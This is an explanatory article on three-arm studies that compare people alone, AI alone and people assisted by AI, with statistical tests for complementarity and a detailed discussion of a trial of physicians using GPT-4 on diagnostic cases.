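# Three-arm studies comparing humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI

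## What the three arms are and what each comparison tells you

A three-arm study of AI assistance is an experiment in which researchers score one kind of task under three conditions, or "arms" (a term from clinical trials): people working without the AI, people working with it, and the AI working with nobody to change its answers. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) call them human-alone, human-with-AI and AI-alone in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, an analysis of judges setting bail.

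Most research on AI assistance has fewer than three arms. Developers usually test a new system by itself on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. A benchmark score does not show what happens when a person is given the system as an assistant. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) gives this gap as a reason for running randomized trials. Most trials of AI assistance compare people who have the tool with people who do not, and leave out the tool's score when used alone. A three-arm study measures people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI on the same cases.

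### The conditions and the comparisons

In the human-alone arm, people do the task without the AI under study but usually keep their ordinary resources. Doctors, for example, can still open a reference work or search the web, so this arm is closer to current practice than to a test of unaided memory. In the human-with-AI arm, people can consult the AI or ignore it, and they give the final answer themselves. In the AI-alone arm, researchers give the AI the task and score its output.

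A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its doctors needs to know how doctors using the tool compare with doctors working alone, and a two-arm trial is enough to find that out.

Whether to keep people in the process is a separate decision, which depends on how assisted people compare with the AI alone. If they score higher, their judgement is adding something, perhaps by catching the AI's errors. If they score lower, they are losing more of the AI's right answers than they gain by correcting its wrong ones, and the reason for keeping them has to be something other than accuracy. There may well be one, since Ben-Michael and colleagues point out that in some settings a human must make the final decision for legal or other reasons.

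The remaining comparison, AI alone against people alone, matters most where people now work without any tool and an organisation is considering replacing them with AI. Even there it is incomplete, because the organisation could instead give those people the AI, and AI alone might outperform unaided people but not assisted ones.

An invented example shows what a two-arm study can miss. An insurer shows its claims assessors 200 photographs of damaged cars and asks whether each car is worth repairing. The assessors get 140 right (70%) working alone and 152 right (76%) with an AI tool. The insurer correctly announces that the tool raises accuracy by six percentage points, and installs it in every office. But it never tested the tool alone, which would have got 170 right (85%). The assessors gained only 12 correct answers by using the tool, when relying on the tool alone would have added 30. If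 the tool alone had got 144 right, the two-arm result would have been the same, but the assessors with the tool would have been the most accurate of the three.

The same ordering appears in real data. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support, covering six settings and 8,723 readings. In all six settings, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone. Two of the six gains over unaided clinicians were too small to distinguish from zero, and because the settings come from only two studies, they are far from six independent results. On a coding benchmark in the same paper, people working with the AI did better than either alone. Khosravi and Huo's deployment rule is to keep the joint workflow only if it beats both alternatives, a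 standard the literature calls strong complementarity. Weak complementarity requires only beating unaided people.

When people do a task with AI help, the organisation doesn't see what the people or the AI would have done alone. Finding out takes expert time to redo the task without the AI, and computing to run the AI on it alone.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Researchers compared people with formulas long before they compared people with AI. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the practice to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 background factors were favourable for each person and compared these counts with the forecasts of three prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists were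 slightly better than the counts at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 such comparisons in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction a person weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Meehl originally counted one study in the clinicians' favour, but its statistics were inflated, and on the corrected count the formula equalled or beat the clinician every time. Grove and Meehl later reported on 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the clinician was clearly better in 8. They counted a method as clearly better if its lead was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. In most of these studies the clinicians had all the information the formula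 used, plus more.

All of that compares humans alone with AI alone, with a formula in place of the AI. Researchers added the assisted condition by showing people the formula's output and letting them "improve" on it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, reported that the combination did worse than the formula by itself. In one experiment from 1968, experts received a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and their judgements were less valid than the rule. In another, people tried to pick winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award, knowing that a rule based on team standings was right 70% of the time. Those who knew less about baseball beat those who knew more, apparently because they followed the rule more often, but both groups on average scored lower than they would have by always following it. Dawes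 and colleagues regretted that researchers had by then tried this in only a few contexts.

Meehl also set rules for a fair comparison, the most important being that both sides should work from exactly the same data. Dawes and colleagues applied that rule to some medical studies in which doctors had outperformed a formula. The doctors had seen the patients in person, while the formula had only the recorded measurements, so it was impossible to tell whether the doctors had reasoned better or just had more information.

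### How researchers assign people and cases

Randomization means assigning people to conditions by chance. Without it, people who choose to use an AI tool might be keener or more skilled than those who do not, which could explain any difference between the groups.

In a between-person design, each participant works under only one condition. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, for example, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) assigned 25 physicians to work with GPT-4 and 25 to work without it. The design is simple, but people differ a good deal in skill, which makes the comparison imprecise unless the groups are large.

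In a within-person design each participant works under every condition, on different cases, and so serves as their own comparison. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical consultations, had 101 physicians do six cases each: two with conventional resources, two with an AI chat interface and two with any resource they liked. The researchers counterbalanced the order, meaning that they varied which condition came when, so that practice or tiredness would not favour any one of them. That gave 202 answers per condition from only 101 people. (All three of those arms have a physician in them. A study can have three arms without having an AI-alone condition.)

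The weakness of the within-person design is that working with an AI may change how people work afterwards. To deal with this, Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of assistance into two parts. The immediate effect is the change in outcome when someone gets the tool for the first time. The habituation effect is the difference between having had the tool all along and getting it for the first time now. Together they make up the global effect, which compares having the tool on every case with never having it. If a tool adds eight points on first use but five are lost as people grow careless with it, the global effect is three, and a short trial would give an estimate nearer eight.

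Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost the tool with people who never had it, matters most for the human-alone arm. If the effect is not zero, unaided cases that follow assisted ones give a distorted baseline, which may be too high because people learned from the AI or too low because they came to rely on it. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed dealt with changes of this kind. They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times.

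The AI-alone arm has no participants to randomize. Researchers generally run the cases through the system themselves, and they often add the result as a secondary analysis. Goh and colleagues wrote one prompt and ran it three times on each of six cases, giving 18 answers to compare with the 244 cases that the physicians completed. They analyzed the three runs as three attempts by a single participant. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two groups of physicians. The comparison with the AI depends on using the same cases and marking for both, and on how well the researchers' prompt represents the system.

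Where the tool is a fixed formula, researchers can collect the AI-alone answers with little extra work by running it on every case, including those where the person never sees its output. Scoring the answers may still be hard. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it, so there is no direct way to score an algorithm that would have released them. The trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed had no AI-alone arm, and they could only calculate a range that must contain the difference between the algorithm and the judge. They note that researchers could make AI alone a randomized arm, which requires a setting where an algorithm may lawfully decide.

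Free-text answers need human markers, who may grade an answer more harshly or more generously if they know it came from a machine. Blinded grading guards against this by hiding the source. Goh and colleagues mixed the model's answers in with the physicians', and their graders scored them without knowing who or what had written each one. Graders could still identify the AI's answers if it has a recognisable style.

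### Under-reliance and over-reliance

A person working with an AI can under-rely on it by rejecting correct advice, or over-rely on it by accepting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, separates both from trust. Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will score well even if they can't tell its good advice from its bad.

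To count the two errors, researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes for cases where the person's first answer is right and the AI's is wrong, or the reverse. The table applies them to the insurer, supposing that the assessors gave a first answer for each of the 200 photographs, saw the tool's answer, and then answered again.

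| First answer | AI's answer | What the assessor does | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first answer | Under-reliance | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first answer | Correct self-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Over-reliance | 6 |

In the other 134 cases the assessors and the tool were both right (122) or both wrong (12), and for simplicity we assume that nobody's result changes there. The assessors gain 18 correct answers by switching and lose 6, which gives the 12-point rise from 140 to 152 that the insurer announced. Compared with the tool, they miss 30 correct answers by rejecting its good advice and gain 12 by rejecting its bad advice, so they finish 18 behind its score of 170. An assessor who could always tell good advice from bad would have scored 188, more than either the assessors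 or the tool scored alone.

The uptake rate is the share of correctable mistakes that people correct, here 18 of 48, or 38%. The harmful switch rate is the share of right answers that people give up when the AI wrongly contradicts them, here 6 of 18, or 33%. Because the denominators differ, people can lose fewer right answers than they gain even when the harmful switch rate is higher than the uptake rate.

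Averages like these can also hide large differences between cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with the help of two AIs. Overall, they missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help (under-reliance) and gave up 1.7% of the answers they first had right (over-reliance). But under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs backed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance rose above 10% when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

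A between-person trial that records only final answers cannot fill in such a table, because it lacks the assisted group's first answers. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer before and after the advice. This design is somewhat less realistic, since people at work often see the AI's answer straight away, and committing to an answer first may make them slower to drop it. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices, so they are weaker evidence of how doctors or judges use advice in their own field.

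## Strong and weak complementarity, and how to test for them

A three-arm study gives an average score for each condition. Write H for people alone, A for the AI alone and T for people with the AI (the "team"), and suppose that higher scores are better. The two benchmarks are then:

- Weak complementarity: T > H
- Strong complementarity: T > H and T > A, or equivalently T > max(H, A)

Here max(H, A) means the larger of H and A. A team that reaches strong complementarity always reaches weak complementarity too. For measures such as time or error, where lower is better, the inequality signs reverse.

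The distinction comes from psychological research on small groups, where strong synergy means that a group does better than its best member working alone, and weak synergy often means only that it does better than its average member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) extended both terms to people working with AI in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They note that there is plenty of evidence for weak synergy in human groups but little for strong synergy.

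Authors use "weak" in different ways. In their preprint, Vaccaro and colleagues used "weak synergy" for teams that beat either the person or the AI but not both. A reviewer objected that synergy implies a benefit to both partners, whereas the AI usually gains nothing from helping a person. Vaccaro and colleagues agreed and renamed the two benchmarks "human augmentation" and "human-AI synergy", as shown by their replies in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) uses "synergy" for a rise of 29 percentage points in people's own performance with GPT-4o, which is weak complementarity in the terms used here.

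The choice of definition can change the verdict on the same scores, as these invented results show.

| People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Beats people alone (weak complementarity) | Beats the average of the two | Beats one but not both | Beats both (strong complementarity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 | 73 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 70 | 80 | 78 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 70 | 80 | 85 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
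| 80 | 70 | 76 | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In the last row the AI has made people worse, yet two of the definitions of "weak" still count it as a success.

### Early tests of strong complementarity

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed experiments which had reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In nearly all of them, the AI alone did better than people working with the AI. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another on estimating house prices, people's average error fell from $331,000 to $232,000 with the AI's help, but the AI's own average error was $200,000.

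Bansal and colleagues suspected that these AIs were too far ahead of the people for a team to add anything, so they ran an experiment in which people and AI were about equally good. The 1,626 online workers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers selected reviews on which the AI scored 84%, close to what unaided people had scored in a pilot. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. For the reviews, the researchers also paid a bonus for scores above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

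Every assisted condition beat both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding explanations did not improve on this. The experiment shows that simple assistance can achieve strong complementarity when people and the AI perform similarly alone. The researchers chose the examples to make the scores match, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often people and AI are so closely matched on real tasks.

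Researchers also wanted a single number for comparing teams across tasks. Campero and colleagues (2022), in *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems*, proposed a ratio:

T / max(H, A)

A ratio above 1 means strong complementarity. Across 79 published results, the mean and median ratios were both about 1, and over half of the ratios were below 1. The highest, 1.36, came from a question-answering task on which people scored 57%, the AI 50% and the two together 78%. The lowest, 0.44, came from a task of editing food ingredients, on which people scored 17%, the AI 75% and the two together 33%.

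These results were lower than researchers in the field expected. For a later version, *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, the team surveyed researchers who had published such experiments in 2021, and 49 replied. Their median guess was that the human-AI system would beat the better baseline in half of the experiments, with an average ratio of 1.2. The actual figures were 38% and 0.96.

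The ratio's size depends on how you express the score. If accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, the ratio is only 1.13, although the team has halved the number of mistakes. To address this, the researchers offered a second version that divides the odds of being right (the share right over the share wrong) instead of the shares right. The odds go from 4 to 9, so the ratio becomes 2.25. On one real task, finding abnormalities in endoscopic images, this changed the ratio from 1.03 to 1.75. Using odds can make a gain or a loss look larger but never turns one into the other.

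Campero and colleagues also ran an experiment for which the ratio cannot be calculated. Fifty people who could not program wrote software with GPT-3, an early large language model, and did about as well as programmers using the same model, at lower cost. Neither they nor GPT-3 could have done the task alone, so there was no baseline to divide by. The group's revision for *Nature Human Behaviour*, Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, dropped the GPT-3 experiments and replaced the ratio with Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

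### Why overlapping errors limit a team

How much a team can gain depends on whether the person and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. Suppose that they each answer the same 100 cases separately, with these results:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Out of 100 cases, the AI gets 80 right and the person gets 70 right, and both are wrong in 10. A perfect chooser, who always picks the right answer if either side has it, therefore scores 90. Choosing between their answers can add at most 10 to the AI's score, because only the person is right in 10 cases.

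With the accuracies fixed at 70 and 80, the limit changes a lot depending on how much the errors overlap. The error correlation in the table below measures this overlap. It is 0 when the person's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and positive when the two tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

| Pattern | Both right | Only AI right | Only person right | Neither right | Error correlation | Perfect chooser |
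|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is wrong whenever the AI is | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0.76 | 80 |
| The example above | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.22 | 90 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| Never both wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | −0.33 | 100 |

In the top row, the person cannot improve on the AI's performance, however well the two work together. This is more likely when the AI is much more accurate than the person, which is why Bansal and colleagues matched accuracies in their experiment. Matching is not enough by itself, though. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 20.1% on the LSAT questions but by only 2.2% on the book reviews, where the AI was right about few of the reviews that people found hard.

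Real people do not always choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In the 100-case example, exactly one of the two is right in 30 cases, the AI in 20 and the person in 10. To beat the AI, the team must get more than 20 of those 30 right. Choosing by coin toss would get 15 right on average, for a total score of 75, halfway between the person and the AI.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, set out to prove when a team can beat its better member. They consider any rule that takes the two answers, along with how confident the person and the AI each are, and produces a final answer. Their main theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and has two parts:

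- If the error correlation is below a certain threshold, some rule of this kind beats both the person and the AI.
- If it is at or above the threshold, no such rule does, and the best available policy is always to use the more accurate of the two.

A rule that combines the person's and the AI's answers can only beat the better party on questions where the two disagree. It must pick the right answer on more of those questions than that party would, using only their confidence. As errors overlap more, both sides are unsure in a larger share of the disagreements, so confidence helps less. When the person and the AI are equally accurate and not much better than chance, combining them can beat either alone only if their error correlation is below a threshold roughly equal to their accuracy. If each is right 55% of the time, that threshold is about 0.55. It falls when there are more than two options.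 Guo and colleagues divide it by the square root of one less than the number of options, so the threshold for a ten-option question is a third of that for a yes-or-no question.

They checked their predictions against 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers, and the correlation between predicted and actual team accuracy was 0.94. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the accuracy of a team's members can already predict much of the team's accuracy.

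The formulas need more caution than the general argument. The simple threshold applies only near chance, yet the paper illustrates it with two parties who are each 80% accurate. For the 100-case example, the more general formula gives a threshold of 1.53, which rules nothing out because a correlation can't exceed 1. A companion formula for the best achievable accuracy gives an impossible 75% for two parties who guess at random and whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. The paper leaves the full derivations for unequal parties to an extended version. Until others have checked those, the safer test is to count the disagreements, as above.

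The limits also apply only to choosing between existing answers. If a doctor and a chatbot discuss a case, they may reach a diagnosis that neither had thought of, and so score above the perfect chooser. Guo and colleagues exclude this kind of exchange from their results.

### Testing a team against both baselines

The obvious test for strong complementarity, checking whether the team beats the higher of the two measured baseline scores, uses a benchmark that is too high on average. Suppose that people alone and the AI alone both have a true accuracy of 75%. On a sample of 100 cases, each measured score will typically be off by about four points. If the two errors are unrelated, the higher score will average 77.4%. A team with a true accuracy of 77% would be better than both baselines but would score below the benchmark on average.

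The bias shrinks as the sample grows, and it almost disappears when one baseline scores well above the other. With true scores of 70 and 80, as in the example, it is less than a tenth of a point. Testing several forms of assistance and reporting only the best can create a bias in the opposite direction. In the data behind *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-AI Systems*, keeping only the best result from each paper raised the share of results above 1 from 38% to 56%.

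Khosravi and Huo avoid the inflated benchmark by testing the team against each baseline separately. They estimate the gain over people alone, D_H = T − H, and the gain over the AI alone, D_A = T − A. For each, they calculate a lower confidence bound, which falls below the true gain 95% of the time. They declare strong complementarity only if both bounds are above zero, or above a larger margin that the organisation set in advance.

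Requiring the team to beat both humans alone and AI alone is called an intersection-union test. Researchers who run two tests normally have to make each one stricter, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Here they can run each test at the 5% level, because they claim strong complementarity only if the team passes both. If that claim is false, the team doesn't really beat at least one baseline, say the AI. The chance that it passes the comparison with the AI by luck is at most 5%, and requiring it to pass the other comparison too can't raise that chance. Researchers would need a correction if they claimed success after the team passed either test.

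The price is that a team has to pass both tests, so a study needs enough cases for the harder one. Khosravi and Huo give a formula for a sufficient number of cases, n, which is approximate because it relies on the estimates following a normal distribution:

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × max[ s_H² / (D_H − m_H)², s_A² / (D_A − m_A)² ]

The terms are:

- D_H and D_A are the true gains over people alone and over the AI alone.
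- m_H and m_A are the margins by which the team must win, which can be zero.
- s_H² and s_A² are the variances of the two gains from case to case.
- z₁ depends on the risk of a false claim. It is 1.645 for a 5% risk.
- z₂ depends on how likely the study should be to detect strong complementarity if it exists. For a chance of at least 80% it is 1.282, which gives each comparison a 90% chance of success, so that the two together fail at most 20% of the time.

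Suppose the team in the 100-case example scores 85. It is right in all 60 cases that both the person and the AI got right, in 17 of the 20 that only the AI got right, and in 8 of the 10 that only the person got right. The team therefore gets 8 cases right that the AI got wrong and 3 wrong that the AI got right, a gain of 5 points with a variance of 0.1075. Compared with the person, it gets 17 more cases right and 2 wrong, a gain of 15 points with a variance of 0.1675. With no margin required, the formula gives a sample size of 64 cases for the comparison with the person and 369 for the comparison with the AI, so the study needs 369. If the organisation wants the team to beat the AI by at least 2 points, the study needs 1,023.

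A study large enough to show that an AI helps people can therefore be much too small to show that the people help the AI. When such a study reports no significant difference between the team and the AI, the team may still be better or worse by an amount that matters. If the team is not truly better than the AI, adding more cases will not show a significant advantage, except by chance.

These calculations assume that the researchers score the same cases in every condition and compare the results case by case. A hard case lowers the score in every arm, so comparing case by case removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty. If each condition had its own set of cases, the researchers would need 985 cases per condition instead of 369 to detect the same 5-point gain over the AI. The same person can't fairly do one case twice, so different people usually answer it with and without the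 AI.

Pairing requires results for individual cases. Khosravi and Huo note that some coding benchmarks publish only one overall score per condition, so the variance of the gains can't be calculated. Their formula also treats the cases as independent. If only three radiologists read all 369 scans, the study has measured those three precisely, but other radiologists might use the AI quite differently.

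### Complementarity on average and for individuals

People working with an AI can beat both baselines on average even when no individual scores higher than the better of their solo score and the AI's score. Suppose the AI scores 80, while half of the staff score 60 alone and the other half score 90, so people alone average 75. With the AI available, the weaker half copy it and score 80, while the stronger half ignore it and score 90. The average is now 85, above both baselines, so the group shows strong complementarity.

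But nobody has combined their own judgement with the AI's. The organisation could get the same result by letting the stronger half work alone and giving the other half's cases to the AI. To detect this, researchers need an individual measure. For a person who scores h alone and t with the AI, it is

t − max(h, A)

This is zero for everyone in the example. The benchmark averaged over all staff is 85 instead of 80, because each person now has to beat their own better option.

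The individual measure is hard to estimate. A between-person trial scores each person either alone or with AI, but not both. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the spread of scores in the two groups to calculate the smallest share of people who must have gained. A within-person trial gives both scores, but usually from only a few cases each. Someone with a true accuracy of 80% who does six cases alone will typically score about 16 points too high or too low, and taking the larger of that score and the AI's inflates each person's benchmark.

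### Which benchmark matters

The argument for strong complementarity assumes that an organisation can choose between people alone, the AI alone and the two together, that it should choose whichever does best, and that the study's score measures what "best" means to the organisation. If so, people and AI should work together only when the team beats both baselines. Bansal and colleagues take this view, writing that a rational developer would deploy a team only if it adds value to the decision. Vaccaro and colleagues think most people who talk about the potential of human-AI systems already assume this, since otherwise they would just use people or AI alone, whichever does better.

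The first premise does not hold where law or accountability requires a human decision-maker. The choice is then between people with the AI and people without it, and weak complementarity is enough to decide between them. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

Safety is a different kind of reason from law, however, because whether the AI alone would be more dangerous than a doctor using it is a factual question that an AI-alone arm would test. Leaving out the arm because automation is unsafe assumes the answer. Even where the law rules out using the AI alone, the AI's score is useful because it shows how much accuracy is lost by requiring a human and how much people could gain by learning to use the AI better.

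In Nature Human Behaviour's review file, a reviewer of Vaccaro and colleagues' paper argued that hospitals and courts insist on human involvement because they worry about rare, serious errors, which an average score does not capture. The reviewer added that in software, even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a system. Vaccaro and colleagues replied that researchers could make the score reflect how serious different errors are. They also thought that comparing the human-AI team with people alone was suitable for high-stakes work.

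Researchers can apply the strong benchmark to harm instead of accuracy by weighting each error by the harm it does. Suppose that the AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 100 cases, and two of them are each as harmful as 50 ordinary mistakes. Its total harm is 18 + 100 = 118. Doctors using the AI might be less accurate, with 25 mistakes, but if only one of those were that serious, their total harm would be 24 + 50 = 74.

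This is hard to measure. If the AI makes a disastrous error once in 1,000 cases, a study of 100 cases has about a 90% chance of containing none. Most three-arm studies are therefore too small to show whether people catch such errors. They don't refute the reviewer's concern, but they also give a hospital no evidence that its doctors catch these errors. People tend to accept wrong advice more often when the AI is usually right, so it would be unwise to assume that doctors will catch them.

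Another reviewer pointed to considerations that a score may never capture, such as whether an accurate solution is compatible with human values. If those considerations are the real reason an organisation involves people, strong complementarity is the wrong test, and the organisation ought to say what the people are there to protect.

The strong benchmark can also be too lenient. A team that beats the AI by one point meets the benchmark, even though the AI alone may be far quicker and cheaper. An organisation can account for this by including time and pay in the score or by requiring the team to win by a set margin, as in the formula above.

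Other researchers favour testing people with AI because of the effect on AI development. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab argues that benchmarks of AI alone reward systems that replace people, and it proposes "centaur evaluations", which test whether a model helps a person work better, faster or more safely. Kulveit, Gavenčiak and colleagues likewise want the field to shift its focus from autonomous performance to human-AI teams, a change they expect to benefit society. This is a good argument for adding an assisted arm to ordinary AI benchmarks, but not for leaving out the AI's own score.

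Developers who aimed only to raise people's scores could succeed by building a model that does the whole task while people copy its answers. The reviewer who objected to the word "synergy" made the related point that Google, Word and almost any other useful program would show weak complementarity.

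## Physicians with GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases

At the end of 2023, Goh and colleagues tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' reasoning about difficult diagnoses. They recruited 50 physicians through Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and the University of Virginia. Twenty-six were attendings (fully trained doctors) and 24 were residents, who are still training in a specialty. Most worked in internal medicine. Half could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half could use their usual resources but were told not to use any language model.

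Each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes, and the researchers asked them to put quality ahead of finishing. The vignettes came from a set of 105 cases that researchers had used since a 1994 study of diagnostic software. Each gave a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The cases had never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Four of the researchers picked the six, looking for variety and avoiding cases that were very simple or extremely rare. They also rewrote phrases that gave the diagnosis away, replacing "livedo reticularis", for example, with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash.

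The researchers later released one of the six cases as an illustration. According to The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, the patient was a 76-year-old man with severe pain in his lower back, buttocks and calves when he walked. The pain began a few days after doctors widened one of his coronary arteries with a balloon. He also felt feverish, and tests showed new anaemia and a build-up of waste products that the kidneys normally remove. The correct diagnosis was cholesterol embolism, in which pieces of cholesterol break off from an artery and block other blood vessels.

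Physicians had to do more than name the disease. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. The rubric awarded:

- up to 1 point for each plausible diagnosis
- up to 2 points for the findings that supported each diagnosis, and up to 2 for the findings that opposed it
- 2 points for the best final diagnosis, or 1 for a plausible or insufficiently specific one
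- up to 2 points for each next step

The final diagnosis therefore counted for only about a tenth of the marks. Two graders marked each answer without knowing which group it came from, and met to discuss any scores that differed by more than 10%.

The physicians completed a median of five cases each. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the researchers estimated that access to GPT-4 raised scores by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 8. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 8 points, the effect the trial was designed to detect. The trial found no significant improvement, but it did not show that access to GPT-4 makes no difference.

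Physicians with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of giving a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct as those without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.0, so the trial could not rule out either no benefit or a large one. They were also an estimated 82 seconds faster per case, with an interval from 195 seconds faster to 31 seconds slower. In *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, Goh suggested that the time savings alone could justify using language models, but the trial was too small to show that GPT-4 saved time.

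### How the researchers produced the AI-alone score

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. The researchers wrote its prompt following published advice on prompt design and refined it over several attempts. The prompt was zero-shot, meaning it contained no worked examples. For each of the six cases, a physician on the research team entered this prompt with the vignette and its questions, and left GPT-4's response unedited. The team ran each case three times, in separate sessions, and the graders marked all 18 answers blind.

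Goh and colleagues do not say in their methods which cases they refined the prompt on. If they used the six test cases, the score may be slightly too high, because they would have kept whatever wording happened to suit those cases.

"Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning" describes its AI-alone comparison as secondary and exploratory. The trial's main purpose was to compare physicians with and without GPT-4, and the researchers did not adjust the secondary results for multiple comparisons. They tested GPT-4 alone against only the unassisted physicians, and it scored 16 percentage points higher (95% CI 2 to 30). They also concluded that GPT-4 alone had outperformed the physicians using it, but reported no test or interval for that difference. The median scores were 92% for GPT-4 alone and 76% for the physicians using it, which is also a difference of 16 points, so it is easy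 to mistake the reported interval for a comparison with the assisted group.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later ran a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same six cases and compared it with all three groups from the original trial. It scored 4.4 points above GPT-4 alone and 18.6 points above the physicians with GPT-4, which implies a lead of roughly 14 points for GPT-4 alone over those physicians. If the confidence interval for that lead is about as wide as the one for GPT-4 alone against physicians without it, it runs from roughly 0 to 28. GPT-4 probably outscored the physicians using it on these cases, but the evidence is borderline.

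The intervals are so wide partly because the researchers counted GPT-4's runs as attempts by one participant. That was right, since runs of the same model tend to share its strengths and mistakes. Another hundred runs would have measured GPT-4's score on these six cases more precisely, but they wouldn't have shown how it would do on other cases.

### What the 92% supports

The score supports the limited claim that GPT-4, given a tidy written case and a carefully prepared prompt, could write answers that earned more marks than most physicians earned in about nine minutes. The assisted physicians therefore had access to a tool that could have raised their scores. The 92% is not the share of diagnoses GPT-4 got right, because nine-tenths of the marks were for other things.

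The vignettes also tested only part of diagnosis, because a clinician had already interviewed and examined the patient, decided which findings mattered and written them up. Goh and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat their results as support for AI diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

Brodeur and colleagues used less tidy information, the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. At the first stage, when a nurse had only assessed how urgent the case was, the model o1 listed the correct or a very close diagnosis for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced physicians. By admission to a ward, the figures were 81.6% for o1 and 78.9% and 69.7% for the physicians. So an AI's lead does not depend entirely on clean vignettes, although o1 is a later model than GPT-4, the comparison involved only two physicians, and the records were still text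 that clinicians had written.

The rubric is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it may reward complete answers over good judgement. Jonathan Chen, the trial's senior author, told Stanford HAI that once people feel they have a diagnosis, they may not "waste time or space" on explaining the steps behind it. A physician with limited time might well think of a finding that counts against a diagnosis but not type it, and would get no points for it. A language model can fill in every box in seconds. Goh and colleagues did not adjust the scores in this trial for answer length, so they could not tell how much of the gap came from GPT-4 writing more complete answers.

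But this can't explain why the assisted physicians gained so little, because they could have pasted in GPT-4's complete answers and received the same marks. Their scores suggest that few did.

### Why access to GPT-4 helped so little

Goh and colleagues think prompting skill may explain GPT-4's lead. A language model's output depends heavily on how people phrase a request, and the physicians had no training in prompting. They suggest training doctors to write better prompts, or having hospitals build ready-made prompts into their systems. They also suggest changing the chatbot so that, for example, it points out findings that do not fit the diagnosis.

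The physicians' chat logs fit more than one explanation. Chen told The Star that the physicians used GPT-4 like a search engine, asking, for example, whether cirrhosis is a risk factor for cancer. Only a fraction realised that they could paste in the whole case and ask for a full answer. Adam Rodman, another of the researchers, said that physicians disregarded answers from GPT-4 that they disagreed with.

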